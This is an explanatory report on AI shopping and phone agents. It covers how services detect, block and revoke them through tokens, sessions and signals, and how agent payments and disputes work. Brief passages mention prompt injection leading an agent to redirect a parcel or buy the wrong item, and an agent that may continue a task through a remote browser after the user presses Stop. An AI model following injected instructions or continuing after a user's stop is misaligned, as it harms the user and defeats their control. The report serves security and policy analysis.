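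Amazon does not let outside agents shop in its store. It asked Meta to remove the store from Meta's Muse agent, and Meta declined. Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of Sunday 20 September. Customers who had sent Muse to shop there saw a popup that read, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use" (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Its text also stated that customers had agreed to those conditions. The reports describe Amazon blocking shopping attempts, one of the milder responses available to it, rather than suspending accounts.

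Amazon gave several reasons for the block:

- Meta had not told Amazon that Muse would use the store.
- Muse did not identify itself while browsing.
- It appeared to capture and store customers' login credentials.
- It could open a customer's account pages and purchase history, which Amazon described as "an undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts".
- It bypassed Amazon's personalised pages and so showed people products that ignored their shopping history.

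The complaint about identification is the easiest to support. Deutscher reports that Amazon's terms require agents to include an identifying piece of text in their web requests, and Muse did not. Manic (2026) points out in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that Amazon also couldn't use the milder option of listing Muse in its robots.txt file, because Muse had no user-agent name to list. Amazon instead relied on its contract with customers, partly because a US appeals court had recently lifted an order keeping Perplexity's shopping agent out of the store (Wilson Sonsini, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026).

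Meta did not respond to reporters' questions about the block, but it had said in its launch announcement that Muse can use passwords and payment methods without seeing them, because a secure store holds them. A second agent, Sentinel, reviews sensitive actions such as purchases. Meta's systems can store a password that the AI model never sees, and the customer still has to trust Meta with it, so Meta's statement contradicts Amazon's complaint less directly than it may seem to. Deutscher adds that Meta could, in theory, access the data in a user's Muse, and that Meta was testing a version that would make this impossible.

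The complaint about personalised pages is more commercial. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) suggests that advertising may be part of Amazon's motive. Amazon earned about $68 billion from ads in the previous year, around a tenth of its revenue. An agent that goes straight to a product gives its user less reason to look at ads.

Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared Muse to a food delivery app, which she said should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Amazon's own conduct weakens this argument. In January 2026, independent shops complained that Amazon had listed their products for its "Buy for Me" agent without asking them. Amazon replied that the shops could opt out, and it later asked Meta to respect the same choice.

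The block probably did shoppers little immediate harm. Kitson (2026), in *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta's latest AI agent*, notes that people still rarely buy through agents and mostly use them to research products, so the block was unlikely to have much effect on Amazon's sales.

Three days after the block began, Amazon announced a plugin that lets merchants use its Seller Assistant inside other companies' AI tools, including a test version for Anthropic's Claude (Westmoreland, 2026, *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin*). Shoppers got no equivalent for Muse, but they could use Amazon's own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, which had more than 400 million users in a year, according to *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (Constantin, 2026).

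Meta took two steps in October that might answer some of Amazon's objections. On 6 October, it and the software company Sierra announced the Personal Agent Protocol, which they are developing with Walmart, Shopify, Stripe and others. Amazon was not among the named partners. Under the protocol, a company's customer would grant an agent read-only or write access through OAuth, and the company would decide what the agent could do (Neely, 2026, *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*). About a week after the announcement, Muse began signing some of its web requests.

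Amazon's position has softened only slightly. *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'* (Herrera, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, described outside shopping agents that way in late October. On 17 November, Jassy said Amazon might let them in later if they gave customers a good experience, according to *亚马逊不排除放行外部AI购物智能体，前提是带来优质用户体验* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Amazon itself would judge whether they met this condition, whereas anyone can check whether an agent signs its requests.

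### What the terms forbid

Many services banned bots long before AI agents existed, and the old wording can fit agents poorly. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025) quotes Amazon's ban on "data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools". An agent that buys one lamp is arguably a robot, but it hardly gathers data the way a scraper does. *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, suggests that websites explicitly ban agents in their terms if they want to keep them out of customers' accounts.

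Several services have done so. The table compares terms in force in early 2026.

| Service | What the terms restrict | What they allow |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Robots and data-gathering tools, and agents that do not identify themselves | Access on Amazon's conditions |
| eBay | Automated tools, including AI agents that place orders without human review | Tools with eBay's prior permission |
| X | Automation that works by scripting the website | Automation through the API, within X's rules |
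| LinkedIn | Bots and other unauthorised automation, including for sending messages | Methods that LinkedIn authorises |
| WeChat | Third-party software and plug-ins that its owner has not authorised | Authorised software |
| Anthropic's consumer apps | Access by bots or scripts | Access with an API key or explicit permission |

X distinguishes most explicitly between API and website automation. It permits some automation through its API but warns that scripting the website can lead to permanent suspension. Anthropic similarly directs automated use to the API in its terms, although it sells an agent that clicks through other companies' websites.

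eBay's reference to human review comes closer to what a shop might reasonably worry about, such as an agent buying the wrong thing. But eBay has no direct way to check it, because it cannot see an approval given in the agent's own window.

Customers may also accept new rules without noticing. FashionUnited's *US judge bans AI bot from shopping on Amazon* reports that Amazon's requirement for agents to identify themselves took effect on 4 March 2026. Amazon added an Agent Policy to its seller contract the same day, and its *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* told sellers that continuing to use its selling services would count as acceptance. A seller who missed the announcement and kept trading was therefore bound by a policy that might cover software they already used to run their shop.

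### Phone agents and the Doubao dispute

On a phone, an agent has to operate apps made by many different companies. Android has long allowed this through accessibility services, programs such as screen readers that help people with disabilities. Once the user turns one on in the phone's settings, Android gives it a structured description of the screen, including the labels of buttons. The service can then have Android press a particular button, or tap or swipe at a given point. An agent with this permission can use its AI model to choose the button. Because the user grants the permission for use across apps, the makers of those apps do not have to approve it.

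ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released a preview of its Doubao phone assistant on a ZTE phone on 1 December 2025. ByteDance said the assistant used `INJECT_EVENTS`, a permission that lets software insert taps into the phone's input system. Android reserves this permission for software that the phone's maker has approved, so an ordinary app cannot get it just by asking the user.

Within days, users reported that WeChat had logged them out or refused their logins. Tencent, which owns WeChat, said it had taken no special action and that its existing security measures might have been responsible. If so, those measures treated an unfamiliar kind of control as a possible sign of account theft, and WeChat did not need a rule specific to Doubao. Users also reported trouble with Alibaba's shopping and payment apps.

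ByteDance backed down quickly, saying on 3 December that it had turned off the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. Two days later, it announced limits on using the assistant in banking apps, payment apps and some games, and on using it to collect rewards that apps offer to active users. It maintained that the assistant acted only with the user's permission, but that permission covered the phone and could not oblige Tencent to accept the agent's taps.

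Apps have several defences of their own, though most work better against ordinary accessibility services than against an agent built into the phone's system:

- An app can ask Android which accessibility services are on, and refuse to continue if it doesn't recognise one. This can lock out someone who depends on a less common screen reader.
- It can mark a screen as secure, which makes ordinary screenshots of it blank. An accessibility service may still be able to read the text.
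- On Android 14 and later, it can mark a button or field as sensitive, so that only services declared as tools for people with disabilities can read or press it.

If these fail, the company can still use its servers to look for unusual devices or behaviour and restrict the account. A WeChat user can then lose access to messages, contacts and payments all at once, even if the agent was only comparing prices in another app when WeChat detected it.

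### Whether the customer should bear the penalty

Services have a good security reason to act quickly. When an unfamiliar machine starts operating Dana's account, the shop may not know whether Dana sent an agent or a thief stole the password. Even Dana's own agent could follow a prompt injection and redirect the parcel. A block protects Dana in both cases, and the lamp might be gone before the shop has proof.

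Agents can also affect other customers, for example by buying up limited stock or overloading a service, as Google said OpenClaw's users did. Services can argue too that the customer agreed to the rules and chose the agent.

But these arguments support stopping the agent more than closing the account. A block ends the immediate danger, and a ban adds little unless the customer keeps sending the agent back. When an account is banned, the operator loses one user's access to one service, but the customer can lose much more than the agent's task was worth, including purchased films and books, years of messages or, for a seller, the income from a shop.

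Accepting the terms of service is also limited evidence of consent, because few people read them, and a customer who does may not know whether an agent signs its requests or imitates an ordinary browser. Google admitted that some of its subscribers did not know the rule, which suggests that even fairly technical users can miss it. A customer who reads a warning like Amazon's popup and continues anyway has much less excuse.

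Detection errors are another reason to start with mild responses. In the earlier example, where a third of a detector's flags were on people rather than agents, a challenge would take up some of those people's time, while a ban could make them lose their accounts. A temporary freeze makes sense when there are signs of theft or fraud. A warning or a challenge is easier to justify when the only evidence is that someone's pointer moved like an agent's.

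### What a customer can do on appeal

An appeal is difficult when the evidence is a fingerprint. Dana may have no way to prove that a person made the clicks, and the shop may not want to explain which traits led it to detect an agent, because agent makers could use the explanation to avoid detection. If the agent used an API, the shop can at least name the application, the token and the time. Dana can then say whether the approval was genuine, and the operator can check its own records.

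Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, an online platform that suspends an account for breaking its terms generally has to state its reasons, including whether it used automation to decide. All platforms except small ones must also let users complain free of charge for at least six months afterward, and cannot settle those complaints by automated means alone. These rules mainly concern information that users provide, such as posts and product listings, so they apply more clearly to a suspended seller than to a shopper whose agent only browsed and bought.

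Elsewhere, the outcome depends more on the service's own procedures. After many subscribers complained publicly about the same problem, Anthropic reversed its mistaken bans and Google promised a way to regain access. A single customer whose screen reader or unusual typing triggered a detector is less likely to get that attention.

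## How to cut off an agent without locking out its user

Banning Dana's account would block both ErrandPal and Dana. If ErrandPal uses the API, the lamp shop can instead revoke its token, making it invalid before it expires. Dana's own login is a separate credential, so it keeps working.

### Revoking a token

Cancelling only ErrandPal's access token would achieve little if ErrandPal also had a refresh token, which it could use to get another access token within seconds.

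*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes a standard way for an application to give up its tokens. ErrandPal's software sends the token to a dedicated address on the authorization server, which checks that it issued the token to ErrandPal and then cancels it. The standard requires servers to support cancelling refresh tokens and recommends that they support cancelling access tokens too. When a server that supports both cancels a refresh token, it should also cancel every access token based on the same approval.

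Other parties can also withdraw access, usually through a settings page or an administrator's console.

| Who revokes | How | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Removes ErrandPal from the account's connected apps | ErrandPal's API access to Dana's account | Dana's login, and ErrandPal's work for other customers |
| The shop | Cancels Dana's approval or ErrandPal's whole registration | ErrandPal's API access for Dana or for every customer | Every customer's own login |
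| ErrandPal's operator | Sends tokens to the authorization server | Access with those tokens | Access with any tokens it did not send |
| Dana's employer | Disables the agent in the company directory | The agent's access through that directory | Dana's personal accounts, such as the one at the lamp shop |

API keys are less precise. If three agents share a key, the shop has to cut off all three to stop one.

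Revoking an agent's token also does not stop its program. An ErrandPal agent could still use the shop's web pages if it had a browser logged in as Dana. Only someone who controls the program, such as its operator, can shut it down everywhere at once.

### How long a revoked token can keep working

Revoking a token on the authorization server has no effect on the API until the API receives that information. Some access tokens are reference numbers, so the API has to look up what each one permits on the authorization server, and a revoked token fails at the next check. Other tokens are self-contained, like the delegation token shown earlier. The API can check their signature and expiry time by itself, so it may accept such a token until it expires, even if Dana has withdrawn her approval.

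Suppose a self-contained token is valid for 60 minutes and Dana revokes it just after ErrandPal receives it. An agent that performs two actions per second could perform another 7,200 actions (2 × 3,600) before the token expires. In general, an agent that performs *r* actions per second can perform up to *r* × *d* actions during a delay of *d* seconds. A rate limit therefore also limits the harm from slow revocation. The token bucket described earlier, with a capacity of ten requests and a refill rate of one per second, would allow at most 3,610 requests in the same hour.

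The API can shorten the delay by checking tokens online. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, describes a standard request in which the API sends the token to the authorization server and asks whether it is still active. For a revoked token, the reply is just this:

```
{
  "active": false
}
```

The server should not give a reason, because that could reveal information about its internal records. The API can store a positive reply and reuse it for a while, which saves time but lets a revoked token work until the API checks again. Richer advises services to weigh that risk and notes that highly sensitive ones can choose not to store replies.

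If the 1,000 ErrandPal agents from the earlier example used the shop's API, checking every request would take 200 online checks per second. If the API stored each reply for 30 seconds, it would need about 33 checks per second.

The shop could also issue self-contained tokens that last only five minutes. Together, the 1,000 agents would renew about three tokens per second, and cancelling a refresh token would cut off its agent within five minutes. But each renewal is another chance for something to fail. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes for its own tokens and found they made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk.

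| How the API learns that access has ended | Longest delay | Actions at two per second |
|---|---|---|
| It checks every request online | Almost none | Almost none |
| It stores each online reply for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 |
| It waits for a five-minute token to expire | 5 minutes | 600 |
| It waits for a 60-minute token to expire | 60 minutes | 7,200 |

### Security signals between companies

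The authorization server can also notify the API as soon as something changes. This is especially useful when different companies run the two, since the API may otherwise receive no updates between logins. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025), which publishes standards for online login, approved final versions of three specifications for such notices. The Shared Signals Framework covers how companies send them. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines specific notices, including one that a session has been revoked, and the foundation intends them for "human or robotic users". The third specification covers changes to accounts, such as a takeover by a thief.

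Microsoft uses CAEP in Entra ID, which many employers use to manage staff logins. If an administrator revokes an employee's access, Entra sends a notice to services such as Exchange, which handles email. Exchange then rejects the employee's access token even though it has not expired, and the employee's software must request a new one from Entra. Microsoft aims to do this almost immediately but warns that a notice can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. An agent taking two actions per second could take 1,800 in that time. Rules about which network addresses an employee may use take effect at once.

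The German security company ERNW usually measured shorter delays in *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026). SharePoint and Teams mostly rejected revoked tokens within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. ERNW measured each combination of service and event only three times, so these figures are rough.

Coverage was a bigger problem than speed. ERNW inspected tokens for 740 of Microsoft's own services and found that only 33 supported the cancellation notices. Even for those 33, the software requesting a token decides whether to ask for one that the notices can cancel. A thief with a stolen refresh token could ask for an ordinary token instead, unless the refresh token was tied to a device. ERNW says cutting off an ordinary token can take up to 90 minutes, enough time for 10,800 actions at two per second.

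Microsoft also lets tokens that can be cancelled by notice last up to 28 hours, reasoning that it no longer has to rely on expiry. Such a token could allow 201,600 actions if the thief's activity triggered no notice. ERNW found this longer lifetime at only seven of the 33 services. An employer can shorten it by setting how often staff must log in again. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) calls the narrow coverage disappointing more than four years after the feature's general release, though Microsoft has kept adding services, most recently Power Platform in August.

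Most of Microsoft's notices also concern the employee rather than a particular application. Disabling Dana's work account would stop both Dana and the agent. An employer can avoid this if the agent has its own identity in the directory. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* describes notices that tell a service when an employer has disabled or deleted a single software identity, but these notices work only for requests to Microsoft Graph, an API for data across Microsoft's services.

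The lamp shop cannot join Microsoft's scheme, because ERNW found no public way for other companies' services to receive its notices. If the shop runs its own authorization server, its API can check that server's database of cancelled tokens without outside signals.

### Ending a session on the screen path

On the screen path, the shop can end a session by rejecting its cookie. Many websites also offer a button that logs an account out on every device. That button would log out ErrandPal, but also Dana's laptop and phone. If ErrandPal had Dana's password, it could log straight back in.

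Changing the password prevents that only if the agent does not get the new one. Dana might give the agent the new password to finish another errand, or save it in a password manager the agent is allowed to use. The shop also has to end open sessions when the password changes, because a browser that is already logged in does not need the password.

A local agent that shares Dana's browser is harder to remove. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes an agent that can use every site where the user is signed in. If the lamp shop ended the session Dana shares with such an agent, it would interrupt the agent only until Dana logged in again, when the browser would receive a new cookie that the agent could also use.

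An interruption might still stop a run of wrong orders and prompt Dana to check what the agent is doing. If the shop asks for a code or a fingerprint at the next login, the agent may have to wait for Dana. But to keep the agent out while Dana shops, someone has to turn it off in the browser, which the shop can't do.

Even the user can press the wrong button when trying to stop an agent. Gemini Spark, Google's personal agent, can work in the user's own Chrome or in a remote browser on Google's servers. Google says that if the user presses "Stop" in Chrome's side panel, Gemini may try to continue the task with the remote browser or another tool. To cancel the whole task, the user has to press "Stop" in Spark's own text box. The shop might therefore see the agent leave Dana's session and reappear from one of Google's addresses. The agent would not be logged in there, and if the shop asked for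 a login, it would have to wait for Dana.

### Giving the agent its own login or session

The most direct solution is to give the agent its own login. The lamp shop could let Dana create a sub-account that can view orders and change addresses but cannot change the password or close the account. The agent would use the ordinary web pages, and the shop's log would record which login made each change. Either Dana or the shop could disable the sub-account without affecting Dana's login.

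Some employers can already do something similar. Microsoft Entra offers two kinds of identity for AI agents, one similar to an application's and another, called an Agent User, that works more like an employee's. Microsoft's *Conditional Access (CA)* lists access policies for agents as a public preview, and blocking is the only action available for non-human identities. That is crude for everyday use, but it is what an employer needs to cut off an agent. A consumer service would have to build its own version, and customers would have to use it instead of lending the agent their main login.

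A less demanding option is to give the agent its own session on the same account. A cloud agent normally has one already, and the shop could use a Web Bot Auth signature to identify which session to end. Without a signature, the shop could show Dana a list of sessions with their devices and locations, and Dana could pick out the Linux machine in a distant data centre.

The agent in such a session still has all of Dana's powers. A shop could limit them by offering a delegated session. Dana would approve the agent on a consent page, and the shop would give the agent's browser a cookie that works only for orders and expires after an hour. This would bring some of the benefits of OAuth scopes to the screen path. The shop would have to enforce those limits on every page, which takes more work than issuing an ordinary cookie. Current cloud browsers do not depend on shops doing so.

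Copying the laptop's cookies to a cloud browser, as Browser Use's profile sync does, defeats the separation, because both browsers then share one session. Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), a proposed web standard, could prevent this. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, explain how it works:

1. When Dana logs in, the browser creates a key pair in a security chip on the laptop and sends the public key to the shop.
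2. The shop gives the browser a cookie that soon expires.
3. To renew the cookie, the browser has to prove that it still has the private key, which nobody can copy out of the chip.

A cloud browser could use a copied cookie only until it expired. The agent would then need its own login, which would create a session the shop could end separately. Google developed DBSC to stop malware from stealing cookies. It doesn't separate Dana from a local agent, because both use the same browser and key.

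DBSC became publicly available in Chrome for Windows in April 2026, with macOS to follow. The next month, Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced its general release for Google accounts on Windows, with the feature on by default for Workspace customers. Other websites have to add support to their own servers.

Credential managers control whether the agent can log in again. On 16 July 2026, the password manager company 1Password launched an integration with Anthropic's Claude, according to SiliconANGLE's *1Password brings secure credential access to Anthropic’s Claude* (2026). When Claude needs to log in to a site, 1Password asks the user to approve a particular login. It then fills in the password while Claude is not reading the page, so the password never reaches the model. At launch, the integration required a Mac and did not support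 passkeys.

With this arrangement, a password change can work, because Dana can save the new password in 1Password and refuse Claude's next request for it. But the login takes place in Dana's own browser, where the shop issues an ordinary session cookie. The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords* reports that access ends when the task is complete. Access to the stored password may end then, but the shop's cookie can remain valid. Disconnecting 1Password from Claude would prevent new logins through 1Password, but the shop would have no reason to end the existing session.

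1Password offers a similar feature for agents in cloud browsers, including Browserbase's, and a person must also authorise each use of a password there. Together, the two services give the shop much of what it needs on the screen path. The agent has its own session, and Browserbase can sign the agent's requests so that the shop knows which session to end. Once the shop ends it, the agent cannot log back in with the stored password until Dana approves. All the parts were available in 2026, but the shop can't make its customers use them.

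### The theft of Drift's OAuth tokens

In August 2025, a thief used stolen tokens for Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, to copy data from hundreds of companies. The theft tested how well a service can revoke access on a large scale. Many businesses had connected Drift through OAuth to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the thief had both access and refresh tokens, and that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

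Most of the dates below come from *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the report by Google's investigators. The dates for Cloudflare, one of the victims, come from The Record.

| Date in August 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | The thief begins using Drift's tokens to enter companies' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 | The thief uses other Drift tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
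| 12–17 | The thief copies Cloudflare's data |
| 18 | Last known theft from Salesforce accounts |
| 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 28 | Google confirms the email theft, having found that it went beyond Salesforce |

Field Effect, a security company, says Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August and revoked Drift's connections to Salesforce the next day. Because the tokens belonged to one registered application, Salesloft and Salesforce could cancel them all at once without closing employees' own Salesforce accounts. Every business that used Drift with Salesforce lost the connection, including any the thief had not reached.

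But 12 days had passed since the first known theft. Short-lived access tokens offer little protection over such a period, because a thief with a working refresh token can keep getting new ones. The thief had also finished copying some victims' data long before the revocation. Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce, reports that the thief copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, using an API feature for bulk exports. If revocation took five minutes to take effect, even revoking the token the moment the export began would not have stopped it. The earlier count of actions understates this kind of harm, since one bulk request can copy thousands of records.

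The thief took customer account records, sales records, user details and support cases, then searched them for passwords and keys to other systems. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the copied text and replaced them all, though it saw no suspicious use of them. Cancelling Drift's access could not have protected those tokens, because they were credentials for a different service.

The API credentials helped investigators trace the theft. Larsen and colleagues told companies to search Salesforce's logs for activity by the Drift application and the user account it used. They also published the thief's IP addresses, many of which belonged to the anonymity network Tor, and user-agent strings such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0". The thief had deleted some of the export jobs, but the logs survived. Drift's name in a log entry showed whose token the thief had used, and the IP addresses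 and user-agent strings helped separate the theft from Drift's normal activity.

Revoking the Salesforce tokens also left Drift's access to other services in place. Google revoked the Drift Email tokens and turned off the connection between Drift and Google Workspace. Its investigators advised businesses to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially stolen, which meant checking each connected service.

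If the thief had copied employees' session cookies instead, Salesforce would have had to identify each stolen session or log out everyone at the affected companies, because there would have been no single application to cut off.

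## Who answers for a payment made by an agent

Cutting off an agent doesn't recover money it has already spent. If ErrandPal buys Dana the wrong lamp, she may ask her bank to reverse the card payment. The bank then has to decide who made the purchase and what went wrong, using a process card networks designed for human buyers.

### How an ordinary card dispute works

A card payment usually involves two banks. The issuing bank gave Dana the card, and the acquirer (sometimes a payment company) processes the shop's card payments. A network such as Visa or Mastercard connects them and sets the rules. A dispute over an online purchase usually goes as follows:

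1. Dana makes a claim to the issuing bank, for example that she never made the purchase or that the item was not as described.
2. The bank decides whether to credit her and chooses a reason code, which classifies the claim. Online fraud is code 10.4 at Visa and 4837 at Mastercard. An item that doesn't match its description falls under 13.3 or 4853.
3. The bank takes the money back from the acquirer, which takes it from the shop and usually adds a fee. This reversal is the chargeback.
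4. The shop accepts the loss or sends evidence that fits the code. Against a fraud claim, it might send device and login records. Against a complaint about the item, it might send the listing and proof of delivery.
5. The issuing bank reviews the evidence. If the two banks still disagree, they can ask the card network to decide.

When a cardholder disputes a payment made by an agent, the shop bears the loss unless it wins the dispute, according to *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, which fights chargebacks for merchants. The main exception is a purchase that went through 3-D Secure, a check in which the issuing bank verifies the cardholder, sometimes with a code or a fingerprint. After a successful check, the bank usually bears the loss from fraud, but the shop still has to answer complaints about the goods.

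### When a screen agent buys the wrong lamp

Suppose Dana asks ErrandPal for a dimmable desk lamp costing up to $60. The agent works in Dana's browser and chooses a $54 lamp that is clearly listed as non-dimmable. It pays with the card Dana has stored at the shop, and the shop ships what the agent ordered.

If Dana tells the bank that she didn't make the purchase, the shop can answer with these records:

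| Record | What the shop has |
|---|---|
| Device | The laptop from Dana's earlier orders |
| IP address | Dana's home connection |
| Login | A valid session on Dana's account |
| Card | The stored card, which Dana has used there before |
| Delivery | Dana's usual address |

Every entry is correct and points to Dana. Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0 procedure also lets a shop answer a fraud claim by matching details such as the device, address and account to earlier purchases the customer did not dispute. A local agent reproduces all of these details, so the shop would probably win and Dana would pay for the lamp.

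Dana did send the agent, so that may seem fair, but the shop would have the same records if a prompt injection had made the agent buy the lamp.

Dana could instead tell the bank what really happened. Chargebacks911's *Agentic Commerce*, from another dispute company, says chargebacks were meant for problems such as stolen cards, missing goods and processing errors. A poor choice by the buyer's software is none of these. The closest chargeback code is probably the one for items not as described, but the lamp matches its listing. Chargeflow advises shops to also show that the order matched the customer's instructions, but the lamp shop can't do that because Dana typed them into ErrandPal's window. A bank that compared only the lamp and the listing would still side with the shop.

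Dana's best option is probably to return the lamp. In the EU and the UK, customers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, whoever was at fault. This right generally doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms.

The result could be different with a cloud agent, because the device and address wouldn't match Dana's earlier orders. If Dana claimed fraud, the shop would have weaker evidence and might have to bear the loss. In a fraud dispute, the shop is therefore better off with a local agent it can't detect than with an unsigned cloud agent.

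The card network does not charge ErrandPal's operator in either case. Chargeflow notes that the shop remains the merchant of record (the seller responsible for refunds and chargebacks) and that no card rule makes the agent's platform liable. Dana could make a separate claim against the operator under its terms of service.

### How fraud systems misread agents

A payment must first pass the shop's and the bank's fraud checks, which can block a purchase that Dana wants. The law firm FBT Gibbons explains how this happens in 3-D Secure. The issuing bank's server examines up to 150 pieces of data about the device, connection and behaviour, and approves most low-risk payments without asking the customer to do anything. An agent on a rented server has a data-centre IP address and no normal typing rhythm, so the bank may ask for a code or a fingerprint. If the agent can't reach Dana in time, the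 payment fails.

Shops can charge stored cards while the customer is away, as they do for subscriptions, but the payment has to link back to one the customer authenticated. FBT Gibbons points out that this does not work when an agent finds a new shop, because the customer has never authenticated a payment there.

Fraud systems can also approve payments they should stop. If an attacker takes over an agent in Dana's browser, the fraud system still recognises the device, address and login. A thief with Dana's password could also use their own cloud agent. The shop might once have treated that agent's data-centre address as a warning, but if it relaxes the check to admit customers' agents, it may admit the thief's too. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, warns that a legitimate agent and a malicious bot can look alike.

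Public data on either error is poor. Visa's *From bot to buyer* acknowledges that agents often match the patterns that older fraud systems block, but gives no rate. Mastercard's figures, apparently from the consulting firm Accenture, cover expectations rather than measured fraud: 78% of financial institutions expect agents to increase fraud significantly, and 85% consider their current systems and plans insufficient.

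The evidence on disputes is also weak. Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026), a vendor's article, reports higher chargeback rates for agent purchases in several categories but doesn't give the rates. Chargeflow found no public dispute rate for agent orders.

A higher rate would matter to shops because card networks penalise those with too many disputes. Visa counts fraud reports and disputes together, and in the US and the EU it generally acts when they exceed 1.5% of a merchant's online Visa sales and number at least 1,500 in a month. If *s* is the share of orders from agents, *a* their dispute rate and *b* the rate for other orders, then:

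overall dispute rate = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*

In one of Chargeflow's hypothetical cases, the dispute rate is 6% for agent orders and 0.6% for other orders. If agents place 10% of orders, the overall rate is 1.14%. It reaches 1.5% when they place about 17%. Visa's calculation is more complicated. Chargeflow advises shops to label agent orders and track their dispute rate separately, but a shop can't label orders from agents it does not recognise.

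### Four schemes for agent payments

Several companies have designed ways to record that an agent made a purchase and what its user allowed. The table compares the main four.

| Scheme | What the record contains | Works on an ordinary checkout page? | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Requests signed with the agent's registered key | Yes, if the shop or its delivery network checks the signature | Live purchases at four European merchants in July |
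| Mastercard's Agent Pay | Signed requests and a card token for one agent | Yes, with similar checks | A live payment with Santander in March, and US bank pilots |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Approvals signed by the user or agent, and a checkout signed by the shop | Not for autonomous purchases, because the shop has to support AP2 | Version 0.2, which a wider shopping protocol uses for payments |
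| OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol | A payment token for one merchant and total | No, the shop has to connect its systems | In use in merchants' own checkouts |

Visa's and Mastercard's schemes build on Web Bot Auth. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* that each network keeps a directory of public keys for the agents registered with it. A valid signature therefore shows that Visa or Mastercard has registered the agent, as well as which domain published its key. Each signature must also include a nonce and a label marking the request as browsing or paying.

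#### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Visa's protocol has three signed parts, which identify the agent, link it to a customer, and cover the payment details. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) specifies that the signature applies to one website and one operation, and that the agent can pass along details such as an email address or a reference to a card the shop has on file. According to a Finextra blog post, the payment part can be a hash of the card details the agent will type into a form. A screen agent could therefore use the protocol at an ordinary checkout.

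If ErrandPal had used it, the shop could later prove that a registered agent sent a signed payment request to its site at a certain time. Visa says the signature also shows that the agent had the user's permission. But the agent signs with its own key, so that claim depends on Visa's checks and the operator's honesty. The signature can't show whether Dana asked for a dimmable lamp.

Visa (2026) announced on 2 July that agents had begun making live purchases on the websites of independent European merchants. The agent company TinyFish counts more than 30 issuing banks in the launch but only four merchants, including lastminute.com. Cardholders authenticated themselves with Visa's payment passkeys. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that many shoppers still hesitate to let agents spend their money, so low demand, as well as the small number of merchants, may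 be limiting use.

#### Mastercard's Agent Pay

Agent Pay replaces the card number with an agentic token, a card credential that belongs to one registered agent. When a shop charges Dana's stored card normally, the bank can see the shop but not ErrandPal. With an agentic token, Mastercard can connect the payment to a particular agent and an interaction the cardholder authorised.

The token doesn't by itself record what Dana wanted. In March 2026, Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, developed with Google. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* describes it as a tamper-resistant record that links the consumer's identity, instructions and purchase, and that all parties can consult in a dispute. Mastercard published the specification and planned to build it into Agent Pay. The payment with Santander took place the same month, and the companies called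 it Europe's first live AI agent payment within a regulated banking framework, according to The Paypers.

#### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the approval into two mandates. A Checkout Mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy these items, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. If Dana is present, she sees the final order and approves both. If she is away, she can approve limits in advance, and the agent signs the final mandates with its own key. A simplified record of Dana's purchase might look like this:

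```
Dana signs:        a dimmable desk lamp, at most $60, from lampshop.example,
                   before 20:00, bought by the agent with key 7c1e
The shop signs:    checkout 5530, Model L40 desk lamp, $54
The agent signs:   approval of checkout 5530 (hash 9f2c...)
```

The shop uses ordinary software, not an AI model, to check that the order meets Dana's limits. If its catalogue lists the L40 as not dimmable, the shop should refuse the order. Dana also has to approve the limits on a screen that no AI model controls, so the agent can't simply rewrite them.

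But the agent prepares the limits for Dana to approve. If it left out the word "dimmable" and Dana didn't notice, every signature would be valid and the lamp would still be wrong. The record would then help the shop defeat her claim. Fortune (2026) published a proposal to keep the user's original words alongside the enforceable limits, so that an investigator could see whether the agent had translated them badly. This would be Dana's most useful evidence, but an ordinary checkout doesn't collect it.

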